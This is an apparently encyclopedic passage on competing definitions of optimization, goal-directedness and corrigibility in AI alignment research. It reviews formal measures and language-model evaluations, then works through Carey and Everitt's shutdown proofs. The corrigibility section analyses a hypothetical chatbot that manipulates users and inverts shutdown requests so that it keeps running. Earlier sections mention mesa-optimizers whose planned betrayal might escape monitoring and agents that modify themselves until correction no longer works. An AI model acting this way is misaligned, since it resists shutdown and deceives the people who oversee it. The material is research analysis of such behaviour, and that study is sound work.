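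Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) uses probabilities to measure how far a state has moved. It scores each state as Yudkowsky does and takes the difference between the two scores. Suppose the state is a row of three coins, ranked by the number of heads, with all eight arrangements equally likely. No heads scores 0 bits, one head 0.19, two heads 1 and three heads 3. Going from two heads to three therefore counts for 2 bits, while going from none to one counts for only 0.19.

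Dovetail also uses "optimization power" to mean bits per unit of time, whereas Yudkowsky's measure is the total number of bits. If one process gains 8 bits in a second and another takes an hour to gain 8 bits, they have equal power in Yudkowsky's sense, but the first has 3,600 times as much in Dovetail's sense.

A participant in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, argued in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) that an ordering of states is too weak to compare optimizers. Two systems may take turns being ahead, and without numbers we can't average their states over time. Comparing them at a fixed moment instead would mean choosing that moment arbitrarily. Altair responded that only the later states matter.

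Chance causes a worse problem, which Altair illustrated in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. In the example, five states range from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action leads to B with probability 0.3 and to D with probability 0.7, and another leads to A with probability 0.4 and to E with probability 0.6. If the states have values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an expected value of 2.4. Raising E's value to 5 makes the second action better, and lowering it to 3.5 makes the first better, although the ordering of the states stays the same. Altair accepts this and concludes that agents need utilities while optimization in general does not. The critic replies that most interesting environments involve chance, so people who measure optimization in practice will end up assigning values anyway.

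Starting from utilities has a drawback of its own. *Optimisation Measures* sets out six formal desiderata for scoring an action against a baseline:

- The score varies continuously.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number does not change it.
- Adding a constant to all utilities does not change it.
- It is zero when expected utility stays the same.
- It is higher for actions with higher expected utility.
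- The score of a gamble is the average of the scores of its parts.

Any measure that meets all six conditions is just expected utility, counted from the baseline in some choice of units, even though each condition sounds reasonable. Such a measure would probably add little to ordinary decision theory. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, proposed dropping the averaging condition. The resulting measure is the size of the smallest disturbance to the baseline probabilities that would give an expected utility at least as high, so an agent gets no credit for disturbing them more than necessary.

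### Five cases compared

In the table, asterisks mark verdicts derived from a definition, and the other verdicts come from the texts. The bits column assumes natural orderings, such as "lower is better" for the ball, and a baseline without the process in question.

| Case | Scores bits (Yudkowsky) | Optimizing system (Flint) | Internal search (Hubinger and colleagues) | Moves up an ordering (Dovetail) | Selection or control (Demski) |
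|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes* | Yes | No* | Yes | Neither* |
| Bottle cap | Yes* | No | No | No* | Neither* |
| Thermostat | Yes* | Yes* | No* | Yes* | Control |
| Chess program with tree search | Yes* | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | Both |
| Tree | Yes* | Yes | No | Yes* | Control |

Under Flint's definition, the room, heater and thermostat together count as an optimizing system, because the room returns to the set temperature after somebody opens a window. A chess program, the board and a weaker opponent also form one, since the program can still win after somebody takes one of its pawns.

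A tree meets Flint's definition but not the internal-search definition. It can grow back towards full size after being cut at the trunk, but Hubinger and colleagues regard plants as following rules of thumb that evolution selected. It is harder to show that a search can fail to be an optimizing system in Flint's sense. One candidate is a program that reads once through a list of plans and stores the best so far. If somebody replaces the stored plan after the program has passed the best one, the program never recovers. But it does recover from the same change made earlier, and Flint does not require robustness to every disturbance, so the program may still qualify.

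Every case scores bits, including the bottle cap, so a positive score isn't enough to identify an optimizer. Yudkowsky also requires that treating something as an optimizer shorten the description of what happens. A coin that always lands heads scores a bit per flip if heads is the goal, but treating it as an optimizer doesn't shorten the description "it always lands heads."

### The bottle cap and Dovetail's other hard cases

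Daniel Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018) argues against definitions on which a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. Water evaporates from an uncapped bottle, or spills if the bottle falls over. A cap keeps the water in, so these definitions count it as an optimizer, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose. Filan credits Demski with the idea for the example.

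Filan grants that the cap is not an optimizer under Yudkowsky's definition, since "a rigid object of this shape" is the simpler description. Filan therefore offers a second example that is harder to dismiss. A human liver is complicated, and its owner would earn no money without it, yet it is not optimizing the owner's bank balance.

Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* challenges the same kind of definition with the opposite kind of counterexample, optimizers that fail the test. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments about people who are responsible for an act they could not have avoided. For example, a robot might water a greenhouse while a second robot stands by in case the first breaks down. The first robot does all the watering, but removing it would make no difference to the plants.

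Flint excludes the bottle cap for two reasons. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. And a water molecule moved outside has no tendency to return. Flint declines to answer the question about the liver, comparing it to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This is consistent with the definition, which applies only to whole systems. But Filan wanted a definition that people could check against a program's source code before running it. Flint's doesn't allow this, because it classifies the program and its surroundings together.

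The bottle cap is one of four difficult cases in Dovetail's *Defining optimization*. Another is the trivial target. After any sequence of events, somebody can claim that the exact result was the goal, much as any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Thirty coin flips then score 30 bits. Yudkowsky's condition about descriptions excludes this case because specifying that one sequence also takes about 30 bits. The condition allows a deck of cards sorted by suit and rank, which scores about 226 bits but can be described in a few words. Under Flint's definition, the flips fail because a disturbance would change the result.

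An attractor is a set of states that a system settles into, as a ball settles at the bottom of a valley. Most definitions based on paths count such a system as optimizing, although many people feel that optimization should be surprising or impressive. Dovetail accepts that attractors count and treats agents as the more interesting special case. When a reader of Altair's draft suspected that a solar flare would qualify, Altair agreed that it probably would. A definition this broad can't by itself pick out what is dangerous, so the definition of an agent has to do that.

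In an ergodic system, a typical path eventually spreads over the whole set of possible states. A deck of cards shuffled randomly forever will sometimes come up sorted, but it won't stay sorted. The laws of physics often produce this behaviour, and Flint notes that every optimizing system in a sealed chamber would eventually decay into a uniform gas. Dovetail concludes that optimization can be a temporary property of a path. Flint suggests stating a time limit or assuming an outside source of power. With a time limit, whether a system counts as optimizing can depend on the limit chosen. For example, a young tree in a sealed chamber optimizes over ten years but not over a million.

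### The search in 2026

In March 2026, finding a formal definition of optimization that researchers accept was still one of Dovetail's main research problems, according to the group's *Defining optimization*. In a review of the bottle cap post, Filan reported knowing of no definition that both avoided the post's counterexamples and let people check whether a program fit the definition without running it.

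Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes one attempt to connect the definitions, the conjecture that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the internal structure of one. If a precise version were true, observing a system's behaviour would give evidence about the algorithm inside. The conjecture can only be probabilistic, because a chess program that looks up its moves in a table can behave exactly like one that searches.

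Researchers choose the definition of optimization that their arguments require. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) returns to defining it by outcomes. It starts with a probability distribution over states, a function that gives each state a value, and a number k that represents optimizing power. When k is 0, the distribution does not change. As k grows, probability concentrates on high-value states, and the expected value approaches its maximum.

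The paper shows that when values have no lower limit, a process can meet one of those last two conditions without meeting the other. For example, suppose the highest possible value is 1, and the process reaches it with probability 1 − 1/k and otherwise lands on a state worth −k². As k rises from 10 to 100, the probability of success rises from 90% to 99%, but the expected value falls from −9.1 to about −99. Someone who spoke only of "reaching good states more and more reliably" could miss this difference.

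### Which safety claims depend on the definition

The internal-search definition is the basis of the inner alignment problem, which is to make a mesa-optimizer's objective match the one used in training. *Institutional AI* (2026) still presents mesa-optimization as a structural problem for alignment. If a trained model contains no search, the inner alignment problem does not arise in its original form, but Demski points out that a controller without internal search could still be severely misaligned. It would be less likely to plan a betrayal explicitly, so monitoring for such plans might find nothing.

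Other claims concern effects. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a conception of alignment called takeover avoidance, in which a model is misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". If optimization means internal search, a model that seized control of a power grid through learned habits alone would not be misaligned in this sense. Under Flint's definition, the model and the grid together could count as an optimizing system, but so could a faulty thermostat and the room it keeps at 40 degrees.

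A developer who reports that a model "is not an optimizer" could therefore mean either that inspection found no search in its network, or that the model does not steer its environment towards particular results. Researchers would test the first claim by studying how the network works, and the second by disturbing the environment to see whether the same results return.

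## Testing a definition against cases: goal-directedness

The simplest formal proposal is that a system is goal-directed if its behaviour maximizes some utility function. This seems right for the cat that goes in through the window, which acts as if being near the food bowl had high utility. The usual way to test a proposal like this is to look for a case it misclassifies, and here a single argument covers all the misclassified cases.

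### Why every behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out that the proposal excludes nothing. For any system, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to the complete history of what the system does and 0 to every other history. The system's behaviour maximizes this function, whatever that behaviour is. Even the leaf that blows in through the window passes, under a function that assigns 1 to the exact path it took.

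The robot lawnmower's worst policy, mowing on grey mornings and waiting on clear ones, becomes the best under a utility function that rewards exactly those choices. It is also optimal under a function that gives 0 to everything, because no policy can then do better than any other. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces the point about the all-zero function to early research on inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

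*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts his argument as technically sound but holds that it misses a connection between goal-directedness and coherent preferences. It suggests requiring that the utility function explain the behaviour better than a mechanical account does. Like Yudkowsky's condition about descriptions, this requirement excludes the leaf, because the leaf's utility function has to list every turn of its path.

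### Five tests from the literature

In 2021 the alignment researchers Shimi, Campolo and Collman reviewed what others had written about goal-directedness and organized it into five topics, each of which gives a test for proposed definitions:

- **Goals.** The possible goals cannot simply be all utility functions. They must be a narrower set, or something else altogether.
- **Explanation.** The more goal-directed a system is, the better its goals should predict its behaviour, compared with a mechanical account.
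- **Generalization.** A goal-directed system should adapt when its environment changes.
- **Far-sightedness.** The definition should take account of how far ahead the effects of the system's actions matter to it.
- **Competence.** The definition should make clear how goal-directedness relates to reaching a goal and to reaching it efficiently, which are separate abilities.

Shah's argument shows that the simplest proposal fails the first test. The tests are informal, and the three researchers may not all have shared the intuitions behind them. The researchers used intuitions about easy cases somewhat as a scientist uses data, so a definition could conflict with one intuition if it fit most of the others.

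### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what a system will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. In the design stance, we assume it will do what it was designed or evolved to do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act rationally on them. Dennett considered the intentional stance justified when it improves our predictions.

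*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that picks moves in the Go-playing program AlphaGo is a clear case for the intentional stance, because "it wants to win" is short and a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers.

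To make this exact, Orseau and colleagues call a system a device when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by what it optimizes. Any system can have both descriptions, so they compare how probable each makes the observed behaviour. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average over devices.

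The test case is a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle reacts only to its last move and to whatever is in front of it. In the agent descriptions, it heads for one of the balloons but sometimes makes mistakes. In the table, a lower score means the description makes the triangle's path more probable.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
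|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever a wall is ahead | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, narrowly |

The scores are negative natural logarithms, so each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7. On the straight path to the magenta balloon, the agent description is more than 900 times as probable as the device description. The calculation allows only these two descriptions, so it gives the random path a 0.92 probability of being a device even though neither description fits it well.

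Whether the triangle counts as an agent also depends on which kinds of agents the observer considers. On another path, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. If agents must keep a single goal, the agent description scores 92.1 and the device description scores 64.5, so the triangle counts as a device. If agents may occasionally switch goals, the agent description scores 30.3 for the same path, and the triangle counts as an agent.

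A more general version of the definition runs into a problem if its list of devices includes every possible program. Some of those programs are planners with a goal written into them, so the device description can never be much worse than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues consider penalizing slow programs. But that penalty wouldn't apply to the planning in the agent description, so almost anything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest an extra penalty on complicated goals.

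### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compute a score for a particular goal. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement in predicting a system's decisions that comes from assuming it pursues a utility function U, compared with guessing at random. The calculation has four steps:

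1. Find every level of expected utility that some policy can reach.
2. For each level, find the most random policy that reaches exactly that level. This policy assumes nothing about the system except how well it does on U.
3. Use each of these policies to predict the system's actual decisions, and keep the one that predicts best.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess.

For a system with policy π, the formula is

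MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The maximum is over the policies π′ from step 2. The sum is over the system's decisions, where d is the action it takes in situation s and n is the number of actions available. E is the average over the system's actual behaviour.

A policy facing a single choice between two actions might pick the better one 90% of the time. The policy that best predicts its choice also picks the better action with probability 0.9. With base-2 logarithms, the average accuracy of that prediction is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. A uniform guess has an accuracy of −1, and the policy's score is the difference, about 0.53 bits. A policy that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always picks the better action scores 1.

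A policy that picks the worse action 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score reflects how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They note that anyone who disagrees can make such scores negative.

The lawnmower example shows how far the score can differ from success. A mower that always waits has an expected utility of 4, while the best policy has 6. But the most random policy with that expected utility of 4 mows on about 58% of clear mornings and 39% of grey ones, so it predicts constant waiting badly, and the mower scores only about 0.03 bits. The same mower scores a full bit for the goal of leaving the grass uncut.

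Multiplying U by a positive number or adding a constant to it does not change the score. If nobody knows the system's goal, a researcher can choose some variables, consider every utility function that depends only on them, and take the highest score. The choice of variables also blocks Shah's argument. If U could depend on the system's own actions, any policy without randomness would get the maximum score, so the researcher has to leave those actions out. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs.

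MEG therefore does well on the first two of the five tests, but it has difficulty with generalization because it covers only situations the system actually encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. On far-sightedness, MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a decision can affect next week only through tomorrow, the score for tomorrow is at least as high as the score for next week. A long-term goal therefore shows up in the score for tomorrow, but a system with no goal for next week could also score high for tomorrow. On competence, a score of 0.53 bits could come from a system that cannot do better or from one that isn't trying.

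### The empty maze, the stone and the black hole

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) tests MEG on variations of an example from the MEG paper, in which a mouse moves towards or away from a piece of cheese.

In the first variation there is no cheese. Every walk through the maze is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one pursuing cheese. This is a good objection to the original paper's prose definition, on which a decision is goal-directed if the hypothesis that it optimizes U predicts it well. It does not work against the formula, because the paper had already proved that a system scores 0 for any utility function it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score in an empty maze, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. But MEG measures improvement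 over a random guess, so a score of 0 means that the goal adds nothing to the prediction. A mouse that systematically searches every corridor of the empty maze is a harder case. It also scores 0 for cheese, and to see that it is searching, a researcher would have to measure something it can affect, such as which corridors it has visited.

The second variation replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so whatever it does is optimal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the same proof may already deal with this case. The formula also gives 0 directly, because the stone has only one available action, so there is nothing to predict.

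In the third case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. The proof applies if the diagram has no path of arrows from the mouse's movement to the outcome, but somebody might reasonably draw one. Even then, the formula gives 0, because all policies have the same expected utility, the most random of them is the uniform guess, and the formula subtracts the uniform guess from itself. However, if the researcher also records which side the mouse came from, a mouse that always goes left scores one bit. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how somebody models the situation, and MacDermott and colleagues list this as a limitation.

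Goals that differ only in detail are a more serious problem. A tennis player who wins might have wanted to win, or to win by a certain margin. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar problem when they measured optimal policies on a grid where the agent has to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. As they widened the region from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell, because success became easier and so was weaker evidence of trying. The highest score over all utility functions stayed high, because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares, as they would if only those squares were the goal. The method thus gave a narrower goal a higher score than the one for which the policies were optimal.

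Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the maze. If they compete, a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse has to reason about which. Methods from game theory can handle this, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes goal-directedness hard to compute in such cases, which is a weaker objection than saying the definition gives wrong answers.

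### The same moves from a planner and a table

All the measures so far use only behaviour. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* has an example much like the two chess programs with identical moves, in which one player of noughts and crosses plans ahead and the other looks up its moves in a table. Most people would call only the first goal-directed. MEG gives both the same score, while a definition that requires internal planning, like the search-based definition of an optimizer, counts only the planner.

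A system can also satisfy a definition based on internal planning but not one based on behaviour. If a fault replaces a planner's chosen moves with random ones, its internal planning is unchanged but its behaviour scores 0. So neither kind of definition implies the other. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) give a similar reason for looking beyond behaviour in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*: a brain does not lose its capacity for agency because its body cannot carry out the intended actions.

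It is less clear how much the table matters in practice. If the rules of the game change, the planner can adapt but the table cannot, so a wide enough test of behaviour would distinguish them. A table that also covered every rule change would soon become too large to build, so some researchers distrust conclusions about real systems that rest on tables of unlimited size. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* argues that safety researchers care about a certain range of behaviours in any case, and that even a definition in terms of internal structure has to pick out structures that produce those behaviours.

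Internal definitions have difficulties too, because different mechanisms can serve the same goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then used classifiers to try to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, since sorting points into two classes is hardly pursuing a goal, and researchers studying larger models usually examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs.

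### Measuring language models

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate willingness from capability. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's capabilities for a given goal, and compute

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result at full capability − random result)

Their tasks involve stacking blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement has a random error of about 10%. To estimate the result at full capability, the researchers test how accurately the model measures a block when that is its only task, then simulate a builder with the same accuracy. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm in height. If a model's measuring skill should give 16.8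 cm but its towers average 16.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over a random pair out of a possible 1.8 cm, for a score of about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its skill allows.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four tasks, using three, four and five blocks and running each setting 30 times. Most of the models did not fully use their capabilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once before moving on. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not bring it close to its estimated capability.

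The difference between capability and willingness was clearest when models had to plan two towers of similar height and build them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified tower almost perfectly but did no better than the others on the whole task, so their goal-directedness scores were low. No model did the whole task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they did about as well as expected from their skills.

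These scores depend on the assumption that a short subtask needs less goal-directedness than the full task. A model might also stop measuring because its training rewarded brief answers, which would mean it was pursuing another goal. The study tested models available in spring 2025 and left out those trained to reason at length because they often invented the environment's replies. The scores are therefore poor evidence about current models, though the method could apply to them.

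Mistaken beliefs can also make a system look less goal-directed than it is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it moved through mazes towards a goal square. They tested five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten attempts at each grid. The model chose fewer optimal moves as the mazes got larger and denser. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

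When a door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

To find out how the model represented the maze, the researchers trained a probe, a small network that reads information from another network's activations. The probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares and roughly located the model and the goal, but it was worse at walls. On average, 57.9% of the model's mistakes in the real maze were optimal moves on the map decoded by the probe, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal using an inaccurate map. But often more than one of the four moves is optimal, so some mistakes would be optimal on an inaccurate map by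 chance, and the 57.9% needs to be compared with the figure for maps that are wrong at random. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one. Directly altering the activations changed the model's choices only when the researchers altered all layers at once, so they have not shown that the decoded map guides its moves.

Programming tasks provide stronger evidence of cause and effect. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as an internal state that exists before the action, allows different means of carrying it out, and lasts while the action is under way. The researchers gave a coding model lists of two to four subtasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes. They found a representation of the next subtask in 122 of the model's attention heads, which are components that move information between positions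 in a text. Three tokens (pieces of text) before the model began a subtask, they could turn this representation into a correct description of the subtask about 90% of the time. When they copied the representation from that point into a program in another language, the model carried out the same subtask there about 87% of the time. Both figures are somewhat generous because another AI model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches.

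Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that as the model writes, it rereads the instructions, compares them with the code so far, and works out what remains. It does not appear to hold the goal in memory. The researchers also distinguish goals that persist over time from goals that persist through obstacles, and report that models of this size do not reliably show the second kind. A model can therefore have goals by this definition and still fail the generalization test.

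### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively", because a score measures only how well a system fits the model somebody chose for it. Abel and colleagues argue the same about agency in general. To decide whether something is an agent, an observer must first choose where it ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in its behaviour count as adapting. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can pass for a system with exactly that goal.

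Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective instead of the system. They propose a necessary condition that anyone could measure: the rules by which an agent processes information must change as a result of its own earlier activity. Orseau and colleagues use AlphaGo's move-picking network as a clear case for the intentional stance, but it would fail this condition because its rule for choosing moves is fixed once training ends. The condition also depends on the observer's choices. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that any policy can count as adaptive or fixed, depending on which changes in behaviour the observer counts.

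Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "objective". MEG is objective in the sense that everyone who uses the same system, variables and goal gets the same number, but not in the stronger sense of requiring no choices from the observer. Speed also depends on a choice, that of a reference frame. A passenger sitting on a train is moving at 0 km/h relative to the seat and perhaps 200 km/h relative to the ground. But physicists have an exact rule for converting one speed into the other. Nobody has such a rule for goal-directedness, and Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet defined their frames of reference mathematically.

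*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, replies to the sceptics that a measure relative to candidate goals at least makes the interpretation explicit. This is an advantage over prose, where two people can disagree about whether a model "has goals" without noticing that they have different goals in mind. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

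A relative measure is enough for a developer who wants to know how fully a model uses its abilities on an assigned task, but it is less useful for finding a goal that nobody has thought of. A content recommender could score near 0 for every goal on a researcher's list while steering its users' opinions in a way that none of the measured variables record. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, not as evidence that the system has no goals.

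## Proving which definitions imply which: corrigibility

Researchers use the word "corrigibility" for several different properties, so an argument that a system has one of them misleads readers who assume the system has another. Proofs can show when one property guarantees another.

### What people mean by corrigibility

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong introduced the word to alignment research in a paper called "Corrigibility". MIRI's *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of it, gives their short definition: a system is corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have reasons to resist. The paper also contains a longer description, which Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote and then try to formalize. In that description, a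 corrigible system meets at least four requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

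The words "at least" leave the list open, so a system could meet all four requirements and still not be corrigible. A system that turns itself off immediately also seems to meet them. Soares and colleagues gave a separate list for agents with a shutdown button, which adds that the agent must not press its own button and must otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates that list.

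Other writers soon used the word differently. In 2017 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used it for a broad tendency to help people stay informed and in control, of which respecting an off switch is only a small part. He also suggested that this tendency might reinforce itself, because a roughly corrigible system would help its makers find its remaining faults and would build successors more corrigible than itself.

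In 2020 Alexander Turner looked instead at effects, proposing that people want corrigibility mainly because they want non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive if switching it on does not make people less able to get what they want, whichever of many possible goals they turn out to have. Still other writers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction only because of a limitation, such as not being clever enough to resist or not thinking beyond its current task.

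Simple cases show that one of these properties can hold without another. A program that sorts today's mail and doesn't plan beyond today won't resist being turned off tonight, but it won't help anyone find its errors either. No one can correct a pocket calculator whose case is welded shut, even though it does nothing to resist. Conversely, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that an agent that accepts every update can still do significant damage before anyone asks for one.

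*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) also distinguishes controllability from teachability in agents that modify themselves. Such an agent is controllable to the extent that people can make its present behaviour pass a set of tests. It is teachable if it can still learn from human correction after any permitted series of modifications. An agent could pass every test today and later change itself until corrections have no effect, without intending to resist them.

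### A chatbot and its user

Most of these ideas are too vague to prove anything about, so Carey and Everitt consider only shutdown. They argue that a system is unlikely to resist further correction once it is off, and that a single shutdown request can represent one moment in a longer interaction.

Their example is a highly capable chatbot trained to maximize the time people spend talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask to stop, or it might open a new chat window after the user has asked. In the causal influence diagram, the chatbot therefore makes one decision before the user's request and another after it:

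first decision → request H → second decision → shutdown S → user's utility U

H = 0 means that the user asks the system to shut down, and S = 0 means that the system and any others it has created are off. A shutdown problem is any model with one agent and two decisions that contains a path of arrows like this one. S is separate from the second decision because a system might decide to stop but be unable to stop copies of itself that it started earlier. A user might also pull the plug, shutting the system down whatever it decided.

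The chatbot example also has a variable for whether the user values the conversation, which half of users do. Without manipulation, users ask the chatbot to stop exactly when they don't value the conversation, but manipulation reverses their requests. If the chatbot keeps running, U is 1 for users who value the conversation and −1 for those who don't. If it shuts down, U is 0 for everyone.

Carey and Everitt compare two policies. Under "respect-obey", the chatbot leaves the user alone and follows the request. Under "manipulate-invert", it manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The manipulation reverses the user's request, so the chatbot still stops for exactly those users who would be better off without it. Both policies have an expected utility of ½ and keep the chatbot running for the same users, so a tester who checked only whether the chatbot shut down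 at the right times could not tell them apart.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define corrigible behaviour here using three conditions. U_off is the utility the user would get if somebody turned the system off, with the effects of its first decision left in place. x is everything the user's request depends on, including the user's values and what the chatbot has done so far.

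- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the request is to shut down, the system is certain to end up off.
- Vigilance: if E[U | x] < E[U_off | x], then H = 0. The user asks for shutdown whenever the system's policy would, on average, do worse than being off.
- Caution: E[U_off] ≥ 0. On average, turning the system off does not leave the user below a neutral level of utility, set at 0.

The term do(H = 0) stands for an intervention, like the child's cardboard over the lawnmower's sensor. It sets the request to "shut down" regardless of what the user would have said, so obedience also covers requests the user would never have made.

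A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and the user is always vigilant under it. Respect-obey meets this definition. The weak version replaces obedience with P(H = 0 and S ≠ 0) = 0, so the system has to obey only the requests that users actually make. If every user loves talking to a chatbot and never asks it to stop, but it would ignore such a request, then it is weakly but not fully instructable.

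Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. Whenever staying on would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant user asks the system to stop and an obedient system stops. In all other cases, staying on is at least as good as shutting down. So E[U] ≥ E[U_off], and caution requires that E[U_off] ≥ 0.

### Letting the system decide

Instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. The alternative is a system that shuts down when it should, whether or not anyone asks. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if, for every x that can occur,

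E[U | x] < E[U_off | x] implies P(S = 0 | x) = 1

If the system is certain to be off, U and U_off are equal, so neither can be less than the other. A policy can therefore satisfy the definition only if the inequality on the left never holds. This means a policy is shutdown aligned when it does at least as well as being off for every possible x.

The next table applies the definitions to the chatbot. Carey and Everitt discuss the first two policies, and the other two follow from the same rules. All four are cautious, because being off always has a utility of 0.

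| Policy | Expected utility | Obedient | User vigilant | Shutdown aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone, obey | ½ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate, do the opposite | ½ | No | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulate, obey | −½ | Yes | No | No |
| Leave the user alone, do the opposite | −½ | No | Yes | No |

The "yes" for vigilance under manipulate-invert is surprising, because the chatbot has tricked these users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and nobody would ordinarily call them vigilant. They still meet the definition because it compares shutdown with what the chatbot will actually do. This chatbot reverses every request, so shutdown would never improve the outcome and the user never has a reason to ask for it.

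### The implications and their proofs

The table below shows how the notions are related. Non-obstruction here is Carey and Everitt's version of Turner's idea, which compares the system with shutdown after a change in the user's values.

| If a policy is … | … is it also … | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructable | Weakly instructable? | Yes |
| Weakly instructable | Instructable? | Not always: users may never ask it to stop |
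| Weakly instructable | Shutdown aligned? | Yes |
| Shutdown aligned | Weakly instructable? | Only under extra conditions |
| Shutdown aligned and cautious | Beneficial? | Yes |
| Obedient, with a vigilant user | Non-obstructive? | Yes, and the converse holds, for changes that preserve vigilance |
| Shutdown aligned | Non-obstructive? | Not always: manipulate-invert |

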